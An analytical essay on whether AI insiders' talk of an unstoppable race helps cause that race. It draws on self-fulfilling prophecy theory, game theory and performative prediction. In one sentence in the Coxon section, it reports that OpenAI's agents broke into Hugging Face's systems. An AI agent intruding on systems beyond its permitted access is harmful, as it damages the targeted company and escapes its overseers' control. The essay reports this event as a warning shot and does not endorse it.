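# Do insider claims that AI oversight is doomed make themselves true?

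## What insiders say about the race, and what "self-fulfilling" would mean

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and many of their employees believe the technology could cause a catastrophe if it develops faster than people learn to control it. Governments and outside groups have proposed checks on these companies, including safety rules, audits, evaluators with access to unreleased models, official approval before release, and agreed limits on how fast capabilities may grow. "Oversight" here means all of these outside checks. Insiders, meaning current and former employees and executives, often say in public that competition is an obstacle to oversight. They say a company that slowed down or accepted strict checks would lose its place to a less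 scrupulous rival.

Insiders who say that nobody in the AI race will hold back may be describing the industry accurately, but saying so may also change it. If executives at one company hear this from people at another, they have less reason to hold back themselves, and a legislator who hears it may decide that rules are pointless. The prediction would then help cause the failure it predicts. But people who hear that a race is out of control may instead agree to slow it. To find out which happens, we need to know what insiders have actually said and what it takes for a prediction to fulfill itself.

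### Four kinds of statement

Journalists tend to label all such remarks "doom", but the claims are quite different, and a listener would have reason to act quite differently depending on which one they believed.

Some insider claims are descriptions. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that going slower would buy much-needed time, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Gao's comment accompanies *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development across the field. Gao is describing how companies behave, which leaves open what OpenAI should do about it.

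A justification starts from the same premise and draws a conclusion about the speaker's own company. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the company's approach to safety as its models grow more capable. The rewrite removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to *Time* magazine in remarks that the news site Firstpost reprinted: "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a stronger version, the careful company has to stay in front as well as keep going. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, summarizes that version with some scorn: AI leaders say that they cannot stop the train, but can race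 more safely than the competition. (So8res is the online name of Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the companies.)

An insider makes a conditional offer by saying that their company would slow down if others did. The July signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came close to this when they asked for tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". However, their statement contained no promise to slow down once such tools existed. Pachocki went further in September, when he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might hold every company to a more considered pace, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Anthropic's February policy also addresses what rivals do, in an appendix headed "Commitments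 Related to Competitors".

Other insider statements express alarm. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". If anything, alarm of this kind presupposes that restraint is possible, since there is little point in reproaching people who have no choice. It does not include a forecast that restraint will fail.

Race fatalism is the claim that competition makes restraint or oversight impossible, whatever anyone wants. Descriptions and justifications express it, but conditional offers and alarm do not. Gao is a fatalist about stopping alone but not about stopping together, since Gao adds that "we must coordinate". On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made no exception for coordination, saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*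 (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) sets this remark beside the insiders' warnings. Bessent is a government official, not an insider, and few of the insiders quoted here are as fatalistic.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Benton

Three statements from one week in September 2026 drew much of the attention, and all of them mix the kinds.

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no one else would act responsibly. Coxon rejected that justification. He thought that entering the race's "endgame" was a hubristic gamble that no private company should launch. But he was optimistic about coordination. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging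 Face, another AI company, and in his view warning shots like this had made pacing agreements between US companies more viable. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without a full halt, so that safety work can keep up. He was gloomier about a global race, and thought that preventing one might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

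The next day, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make people cut corners later. He also said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. This comes close to claiming that exaggerated beliefs about rivals drive the race. However, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he was giving his impression of the mood there. He left two months before his equity would have vested, which is a good reason to think he was sincere, but his sincerity is not evidence of whether OpenAI or the Chinese companies would really have slowed down.

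Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right, though the remarks reported here don't concern competition. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. According to the post as quoted by Curi and colleagues, Hubinger believed that Anthropic was making an honest effort, but conceded that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI much smarter than any human). The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* adds a clarification that many retellings omit: Hubinger considered today's models low risk and worried about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

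Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* on September 11, two weeks after leaving the team and shortly before a planned move to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Of the three statements, Benton (2026) describes the race most plainly, saying that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

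Benton's full statement is less fatalistic than that excerpt. Benton also insists that "we can choose to do things differently" and names the obstacles. In Benton's view, the technical machinery for holding back capabilities can be built, but political will and legal cover are missing. Companies that agreed among themselves to show restraint would currently risk antitrust liability, though legislatures can change antitrust law. Benton expected little political will while outsiders cannot see what happens at the frontier, and wanted to demonstrate that independent checks are possible "so the incentives shift". The plan is to change what companies do by changing what people think is feasible. A self-fulfilling prophecy works the same way, but Benton hopes to use the effect to make restraint more likely.

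None of the three said that oversight is doomed. Coxon and Benton said that competition pushes companies toward recklessness but that people could still change this, and Hubinger said that a technical problem remains unsolved. Justifications like Kaplan's are better evidence than the resignation posts that insiders undermine oversight by what they say.

### Competition and control are separate problems

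Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, made both sorts of claim in one thread, which he posted in a personal capacity. In Nolan's summary, Marks said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them toward better behavior. Believing the first claim affects its truth differently from believing the second.

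A claim about competition can affect whether it comes true, because people can change what they do after hearing it. But whether a working alignment method exists doesn't depend on how many people agree with Hubinger, who may be mistaken about it. Beliefs about rivals can still delay alignment indirectly. If companies race because each expects the others to, researchers get less time, and the technical problem may stay unsolved for longer than necessary.

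Technical pessimism can just as well lead people to ask for restraint. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he meant this as a reason to slow down. The word "oversight" also causes some confusion. Coxon told Axios of a worry that companies under pressure might "skip steps in the oversight process", meaning developers' supervision of their own models. Race fatalists, by contrast, say that competition rules out outside checks on the developers.

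### Merton's bank

The American sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay of that title. He defined it as initially "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. His main example is a sound bank in 1932. Like every bank, it has lent out or invested most of its depositors' money, so it could not pay them all on the same day, though it normally never has to. Then a false rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumor hurry to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and their withdrawals make the rumor true by draining the bank's cash until it fails.

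Two features of the story carry over to AI. First, no depositor has to be foolish or ill-intentioned, because once enough others are withdrawing, it is sensible to withdraw too, even for someone who knows that the bank was healthy yesterday. Second, the rumor can later be mistaken for foresight. Merton warned that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start, but a prediction coming true doesn't show whether it was accurate or self-fulfilling. Merton also had in mind an arms race in which two nations that believe war is inevitable arm against each other until that expectation helps to produce the war.

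Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset. That is a lot to ask of a forecast about an industry, since nobody could have said in July 2026 whether AI companies were going to accept outside limits. A looser requirement will do, namely that things could still have gone either way. With that change, an insider's claim that competition makes oversight impossible counts as self-fulfilling if it passes four tests:

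1. The outcome was still open when the insider made the claim.
2. The claim changed what somebody believed.
3. The changed belief changed what that person, company or government did.
4. That conduct produced the outcome, which here means that companies went on racing and effective outside checks failed to appear.

The bank passes all four. For AI the evidence is harder to get, and each link can fail on its own. A rival's executives may learn nothing from a fatalist interview because they already believed all of it. They may come to think worse of their competitors but still spend what they had planned. Or they may spend more, and the legislature may pass a strict law anyway. The "somebody" whose belief changes may be a rival, an investor, a senator, or a colleague of the speaker who was wondering whether to object. A claim can also partly fulfill itself, for example by lowering the chance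 of effective oversight from one in two to one in three, though nobody will ever observe those odds directly.

There is some early evidence, at least on whether the outcome was open. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in late summer 2026, is mostly critical of the company. But in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits it with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including taking in external evaluators and delaying the training of its next major model. A delay falls well short of the unilateral stop that Gao said nobody would make, but it shows that competition had not removed every choice.

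### What can look like a self-fulfilling prophecy

If the bank in Merton's story had already lost its depositors' money in bad loans, the rumor would have been an accurate forecast. The queue might have brought the failure forward by a week, but the bank would have failed anyway. Race fatalists would say that AI companies, likewise, would race even if nobody talked about it, and that people who say so are only reporting a fact. If they are right, the outcome was never open, so the claim fails the first test for being self-fulfilling, however many people repeat it.

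Or suppose that a collapse in farm prices ruins the bank's borrowers and also starts rumors about the bank. The rumors come slightly before the failure, but neither causes the other. In AI, many events could be a common cause of this kind. A sudden jump in capabilities or a stock market listing, for example, might lead insiders to talk more about the race and separately lead their employers to spend more on it. Someone who saw only that fatalist talk rose before spending did might wrongly conclude that the talk caused the spending.

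Zarkesh's letter also raises the possibility that the conduct comes first and the belief follows. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of the others who might lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because a more charitable view would make its own acceleration harder to defend on safety grounds. Individuals face the same pressure, since they would rather not discover that work they took pride in has done harm. If this is right, some race fatalism is a product of racing, and one cannot simply assume that the talk causes the conduct.

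Zarkesh believes that causation also runs the other way, and that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and of China have hampered cooperation. This is about as direct an accusation of self-fulfillment as any former insider has made. But the letter explains the harm better than it explains how those views caused it. It says that Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier, by helping Chinese companies through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Rivals can respond to all of these without having read any interviews with Anthropic's people. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies and around the industry after leaving, so the judgment deserves some weight, but the letter doesn't trace any particular decision by a rival to anything Anthropic's people said.

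A self-defeating prophecy fails because people heard it and acted on it. An early enough warning about the bank might have led the government to guarantee the deposits, and then nobody would have needed to queue. Merton mentioned this possibility too, and called it the suicidal prophecy. Much of what insiders said in 2026 looks like an attempt at one. Gao describes a deadly race to get people to coordinate, and Coxon ends by urging researchers not to treat "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down. The same sentence about competitive pressure might therefore be self-fulfilling for one audience and self-defeating for another, and its wording will not always show which.

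### Three ideas from game theory

Whether talk can have either effect depends on what kind of contest the companies are in. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models that people in this debate often confuse.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. If the rival holds back, racing wins the lead, and if the rival races, racing avoids falling behind. Both would prefer that both held back, but neither has a reason to do so, even after learning that the other is trustworthy. A real prisoner's dilemma is bad for oversight but leaves almost no room for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because beliefs about the rival do not affect the choice. Changing the game itself helps, for instance by adding penalties for racing.

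An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, differs only in that each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only when it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, and which one happens depends on what each side expects. Merton's depositors are in roughly this position, since they are content to leave their money in the bank as long as everybody else does. A believable announcement that nobody will hold back can therefore be enough to make it true. A company's potential gains and losses determine how confident it must be that its rival will hold back before restraint becomes its own best choice.

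Insiders rarely say which game they think they are playing. Kaplan's remark fits either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game in which a company no longer expects its rivals to stop, because the company would refuse to stop alone in both. The July signatories make more sense if they think they are in an assurance game, or if they want the government to turn a prisoner's dilemma into one.

In an assurance game, companies that would all privately like to slow down also need common knowledge of that fact, meaning that each knows the others would like to slow down, knows that the others know it, and so on. Executives at five companies could all be frightened and willing to stop, and still race because each believes the others are as confident as they appear in public. Coxon describes something similar, saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the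 press but express fear in private. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment in *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

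## How a public prediction can change the thing it predicts

John Schulman signed the July statement hoping to change what AI companies know about one another. A confident announcement that nobody will hold back can also change what they know. If we treat such an announcement as a forecast, we can work out under what conditions it will come true.

Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast that x AI companies will hold back over the next year. Some executives change their plans after reading it, and by the end of the year f(x) companies have held back. The function f, which gives the outcome for every possible forecast, is called the reaction function. A forecast that still comes true after everyone has reacted to it, so that f(x) = x, is called a fixed point. For eclipses, the reaction function is constant, because the moon arrives at the same minute whatever astronomers publish.

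### Ten companies

In a hypothetical industry of ten companies, two always restrain themselves and three never do. The other five restrain themselves if the public forecast is that at least six companies will, and race otherwise, perhaps because restraint is only worthwhile when enough others join in.

The only fixed points, meaning forecasts that come true once published, are two and seven. If the analyst forecasts that two companies will hold back, the five race and only the two steadfast companies hold back. If the analyst forecasts seven, the five hold back as well. A forecast of four is below the threshold, so only two companies hold back. A forecast of nine is also wrong, because only seven hold back.

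Now suppose the analyst is a pessimist and publishes a forecast of two. A year later, exactly two companies have held back. The forecast was accurate, but it also led to the worse of two possible outcomes. If the analyst had published seven, seven of the same ten companies, with the same costs and fears, would have held back. No track record can reveal this, because f(7), the number of companies that hold back after a forecast of seven, is never observed if nobody publishes that forecast.

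A pessimist whose prediction comes true has not necessarily done harm. The five companies may already have expected two, or they may have raced whatever they heard. In either case, an observer would see the same result as if the prediction had influenced them.

The example also shows how many companies must believe the forecast for each outcome to last. Suppose the analyst publishes seven but two of the five don't believe it. Then only five companies in total hold back, and if next year's forecast repeats that number, the other three will give up as well. With only one doubter, six would hold back, which is enough for restraint to last. Racing would continue even with three doubters. If three of the five ignored a forecast of two and held back anyway, the total would be five, still short of the threshold. This difference comes from the threshold of six I chose for the example.

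 With a threshold of four the positions would be reversed, and racing would be the outcome that two dissenters could undo.

Real companies may not all follow the crowd. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid the road they expect everyone else to take are hermits. Palacio-Vera found that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when the forecaster could not have made a correct forecast in private. An insider whose gloomy forecast comes true may therefore have been right because people believed it, not because the insider understood the industry especially well.

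Suppose instead that the five undecided companies hold back when the forecast says five or fewer companies will, because they think somebody has to be careful, and race when it says six or more. Seven companies then hold back after any forecast of five or fewer, and only two do after any higher forecast, so no forecast from zero to ten comes true.

### When a correct public forecast exists

Economists once suspected that all social forecasting was like this. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. A forecaster could allow for the public's reaction, but the public would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. In the example of the five hermits, the analyst would keep going back and forth between two and seven.

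Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts from the same year, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied polls that draw voters toward the leader (the bandwagon effect) or toward the loser (the underdog effect). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a version of the proof that can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every forecast that comes true, and a reaction curve shows the outcome each forecast would produce. The curve must start on or above the diagonal at the left edge and end on or below it at the right edge. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet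 the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. A philosopher took it to mean that a forecaster could catch up with the public through repeated corrections, which Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) called a tempting mistake. To calculate the correct forecast in advance, a forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera doubts that real forecasters ever know this much. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) added that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

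The proof also requires a continuous reaction, in which a slightly different forecast produces only a slightly different outcome. Critics have long doubted that people behave this way, and the ten companies don't, since moving the forecast from five to six changes the behavior of half the industry. But the original example meets a different condition. If a higher forecast never leads to less restraint, a fixed point must exist even when the reaction jumps. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) relies on a theorem of this kind. The five trackers satisfy the condition, but the five hermits violate it.

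Heitzig mainly worries that several different forecasts would usually each prove correct if announced. He imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Either 10 percent or 90 percent would become correct once the system announced it. The system therefore can't use accuracy to choose between them, and whichever it reports, it is making a decision about her company. An insider who forecasts either two or seven for the ten companies is in the same position.

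Heitzig would have the system report a range, chosen by a rule set in advance. His basic rule starts from what would happen if the system declined to answer, so for ten companies that race when they hear nothing, it would report only the value two. This leaves out seven, the other self-fulfilling value, so he offers a second version that includes every such value and here gives a range from two to seven. Another option is to publish the reaction function itself: two companies will hold back if they expect fewer than six to do so, and seven will otherwise. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also uses conditional forecasts to get around cases where no plain forecast can be correct. Insiders reveal part of the reaction function when they say that their company would slow down if others did, but conceal it when they say flatly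 that nobody will slow down.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Computer scientists took up the problem because they kept meeting it in practice. For example, when a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts, and they distinguish two ways a predictive model can be good.

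Write D(m) for the data that result once model m is in use, and L(m, D) for the model's average error on data D.

- A model s is **performatively stable** if L(s, D(s)) ≤ L(m, D(s)) for every alternative m. No other model would do better on the data that s itself has produced.
- A model o is **performatively optimal** if L(o, D(o)) ≤ L(m, D(m)) for every alternative m. Here each alternative faces the data that it would have produced.

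Existing data is enough to check whether a model is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what would have happened under other models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing people hear in an echo chamber challenges what they believe.

A coin-toss example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows that a stable forecast may not be the one with the best score. Suppose an event has probability 0.6 + 0.2p when the published forecast is p. A forecast of 0.75 is stable because it produces a probability of exactly 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875. Publishing 0.83 raises the probability only to about 0.77, so the forecast is too high. Yet the average squared error falls slightly, to about 0.183, because the event is now closer to certain and easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about the score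 therefore has a reason to exaggerate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving a score steering, as opposed to learning.

For the ten companies, forecasts of two and seven are both stable and optimal, since each has an error of zero. "Optimal" means only that the forecaster's error is as low as possible, whether or not the outcome is good for anyone else. Preferring seven requires scoring forecasts partly by their effects.

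Repeated updating doesn't solve the problem either. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the data its previous version produced converges on a single stable point if the error measure is well behaved and people's behavior is not too sensitive to changes in the model. The ten companies are far too sensitive for this result to apply. An analyst who first predicts that five companies will hold back sees two do so, publishes two the next year, and never has reason to revise it. An analyst who starts with six settles permanently on seven.

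Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, later removed the restriction on sensitivity, proving that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, even if people react abruptly at a threshold. However, the forecaster may have to randomize. In Perdomo's example, the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and just above it is right on average. That forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, the largest available, because the event has become a coin toss. Forecasting zero would have made the event happen only one time in a hundred, for an error of 0.01. A forecaster can therefore pass every test of calibration while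 keeping people in the least predictable situation available.

### The formula that traders made true, for a while

This mathematics doesn't show that real forecasts have such effects. The best-known case comes from finance, where the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how economists' theories changed the markets they described. *The Scottish Verdict* (Healy, 2006), a review of MacKenzie's book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, sets out his terms. Performativity is *generic* when people outside the university use a theory at all, *effective* when using it makes a difference to what happens, and *Barnesian*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when using it makes the world more like the theory. MacKenzie calls it *counterperformativity* when using a theory makes the world less like it. If executives merely repeat that restraint is impossible, that is generic performativity, but a self-fulfilling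 prophecy has to be Barnesian.

MacKenzie's strongest example is the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (son of the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy) developed in the early 1970s. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, the strike price, on or before its expiry date. The formula calculates what an option is worth from the share's current price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates. Volatility is the only input that traders can't look up, but they can run the formula backward to find the implied volatility, the value that would produce the option's market price. If the theory is right, options on the same share with the same expiry date should all have the same implied volatility, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price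 should be a flat line.

Black sold traders sheets listing the formula's values. Traders used them to look for pairs of options on the same share in which one was cheap relative to the other, then bought the cheap one and sold the expensive one. Their trades pushed the two prices together and flattened the line. The economist Mark Rubinstein then tested the theory, in a study published in 1985, by checking whether the line was flat, so traders who used the formula had helped it pass its main test. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, concluded that the theory succeeded because markets changed to fit it, not because it described a pattern that already existed in prices.

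The formula's fit with market prices did not last. In the 1980s many large investors bought portfolio insurance, a strategy that used the same theory to limit losses by selling stock-index futures as prices fell. The strategy was sensible while few people used it, but when the market dropped in October 1987, so many investors were following it that their selling probably deepened the crash. The theory had treated a fall that large as practically impossible. *Recovering Stochastic Processes from Option Prices* describes how implied volatility on stock-index options has varied markedly with the strike price ever since. The formula may have helped to make itself accurate in the 1970s and inaccurate in 1987, and the main change in between was the number of people using it.

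Healy doubts that use alone explains the formula's early success. MacKenzie concedes that if Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and doubled every price, traders who followed the formula would have lost money and dropped it. Healy thinks the formula spread partly because it was a real discovery about how to trade options profitably. This objection is weaker against race fatalism. A trader with a wrong formula loses money to traders with a better one, but a company that wrongly believes its rivals will race suffers no such loss. It races, its rivals see this and race too, and no company's financial results ever reveal the mistake. A company can test the belief only by holding back alone, which is what it is afraid to do.

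### Promises that turn into requirements

Forecasts about technology can also affect what they predict more slowly, through budgets and deadlines. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described this process in the 1990s. Engineers promise that a technology will reach a certain performance because they need money and permission to work on it. Once sponsors, managers and competitors accept the promise, it becomes a requirement. The engineers have to deliver what they promised, and people elsewhere have to keep up with them. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) drew this and similar studies together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They treat expectations as guesses about the future that also attract investment and coordinate work among people who may never meet.

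Moore's law is the standard case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. Extrapolating from a few data points, he projected that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers came to plan their products around the forecast, because a company that aimed for a slower pace expected its chips to be outdated by the time they were ready. Equipment makers had to have their machines ready on the same schedule. From the 1990s the industry used the forecast as a timetable for engineers, publishing roadmaps that spelled out, years ahead, which technical problems they would have to solve for the trend to continue.

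AI companies that plan around their rivals' expected release dates are in much the same position. But Moore's law also shows that an expectation can do little if the facts don't support it. The doubling continued for decades because smaller transistors were cheaper and better, and because engineers kept finding ways to make them. When this became harder, the pace slowed, although the whole industry still wanted to keep it. In 2015 Intel said its own interval had lengthened to about two and a half years. The roadmaps also show that competitors can publicly agree on a pace, and that pace could be a slow one.

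Researchers have made similar claims about AI policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of government AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. That study described a "lock-in", in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves compared three manifestos with very different politics and argued that each narrows the options people consider by treating the technology's path as settled. Their comparison covers only those three texts and doesn't show that any government would have acted differently if it had read something else.

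### The missing counterfactual

Much of this literature also doesn't show what would have happened without the prediction. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, argues that predictions of superintelligence draw in investors and researchers and lead governments to put off regulation. The future then comes to match the prediction, he writes, "not because the prediction was accurate, but because it commanded resources". He may be right, but investors also had products to look at, with rapidly growing numbers of users, and he doesn't try to estimate how much they would have spent without the predictions. A forecast changed an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it, and describing what did happen can't establish that.

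Even the Black–Scholes case looks less clear when modern option prices are compared with those from before the formula existed. *Option Markets and Implied Volatility* (Mixon, 2009) found that nineteenth-century prices followed the same broad patterns as modern ones, including the uneven implied volatility across strike prices that reappeared after 1987. On this evidence, the formula did not permanently change how people price options. Mixon also found that modern prices lie much closer to the formula's values, as MacKenzie would expect. But the largest change, a sharp fall in implied volatility relative to how much shares actually moved, came as soon as the Chicago options exchange opened in 1973. Much of the change attributed to the formula may therefore be due to the central marketplace. The flat implied volatility across strike prices in the early years still fits MacKenzie's account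 well, as a real effect that lasted about a decade.

The best reply to the objection is that researchers have found the missing comparison in some settings, most clearly in elections, Simon's original subject. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment in which voters who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it. The researchers found some evidence that bad polls reduced a party's vote, and none that voters rallied to the underdog. Vincent Pons and Clémence Tricaud studied 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections, in which the first-round ranking of candidates is public before the second round. According to a research brief in UCLA Anderson Review, they found that the rankings affected the results because voters and parties acted strategically and because some voters preferred a winner. Candidates who finish the first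 round a few votes apart are otherwise much alike, so a gap between them in the second is good evidence that the ranking had an effect.

These studies show that public information about who is winning can help decide who wins. They don't show how strongly AI companies react, because holding back a model, unlike changing a vote, may cost a company billions of dollars. Even among voters, a forecast can defeat itself. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on election prediction markets, this is most likely when the favorite's supporters think victory is certain and stay home, or when a visible forecast motivates the other side.

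But race fatalists also rely on a counterfactual. They claim that companies would race whatever anyone told them, which means that f(x) is the same for every x. The fact that companies are racing supports this claim no better than it supports the ten-company story. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what companies do when their expectations change and little else does, such as a firm that revises its plans after learning that a rival has delayed a model.

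## When an AI race turns on what each side expects of the other

A fatalist prediction can make itself true in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game a company is in depends on what it gains or loses when both it and its rival hold back, when both race, when it races alone, and when it holds back alone.

### The threshold belief

Imagine two companies that must each decide whether to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them, counting both its profits and the risk of a disaster. The other company is in the same position.

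| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

These payoffs make an assurance game, because holding back is better if the rival holds back (4 against 3) and racing is better if the rival races (2 against 0). Let p be the probability the company assigns to its rival holding back. The company's expected payoff is then 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing if 4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3. This minimum probability, 2/3, is the company's threshold belief.

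Suppose the company starts with p = 0.75. Holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so it holds back. Then an executive at the rival says in an interview that nobody in the industry will slow down, and p drops to 0.6. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the company races. The rival sees this and races too, and the executive appears to have been right. Fatalist talk matters only if it pushes a listener's confidence across the threshold, so a drop of the same size from 0.95 to 0.8, or from 0.5 to 0.35, would have changed nothing.

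If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would capture the whole market, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p). That is more than the 4p from holding back for every p between 0 and 1. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and fatalism describes the race correctly without causing it. Holding back can also be the best choice whatever the rival does. If the other payoffs stay as they were in the original table, but a two-sided race is so dangerous that holding back alone is worth 3 instead of 0, even a company that fully believed the fatalists' claim would hold back.

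In an assurance game, a company loses 2 by holding back if its rival races, and gains 1 by holding back if its rival does too. The threshold for how confident the company must be that its rival will hold back is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/(2 + 1). The company needs more confidence if it is more afraid of falling behind, and less if it sees more value in mutual restraint.

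### Disagreements about the payoffs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a country that pauses always becomes less secure than if it had kept going. This conclusion follows from the definition of security, which leaves out any disaster that would also hit the country that caused it. The dilemma is real for leaders who care only about relative capability, but it may not hold for those who also fear losing control of their own systems.

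In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs one at a time. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. They represent the racers' view with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race would increase several catastrophic risks and leave less time for safety research. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not get a decisive lead if rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centers. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks further.

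Only the last change produces an assurance game. After the first change, racing is still better whatever the rival does. After the second, racing and restraint are equally good for a country that is certain its rival will hold back, but the slightest doubt makes racing better. A reader could therefore accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers of a race, doubt that cooperation would bring the extra benefits, and still think racing is the rational choice. They also warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the one-third threshold in their final version is only an illustration.

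*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a bolder argument from the racers' own assumptions. People who want the United States to race usually believe that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate every other country militarily. If so, rivals would have reason to attack before the project was finished, and losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people the power to overthrow their own government. A country that understood this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected someone else to.

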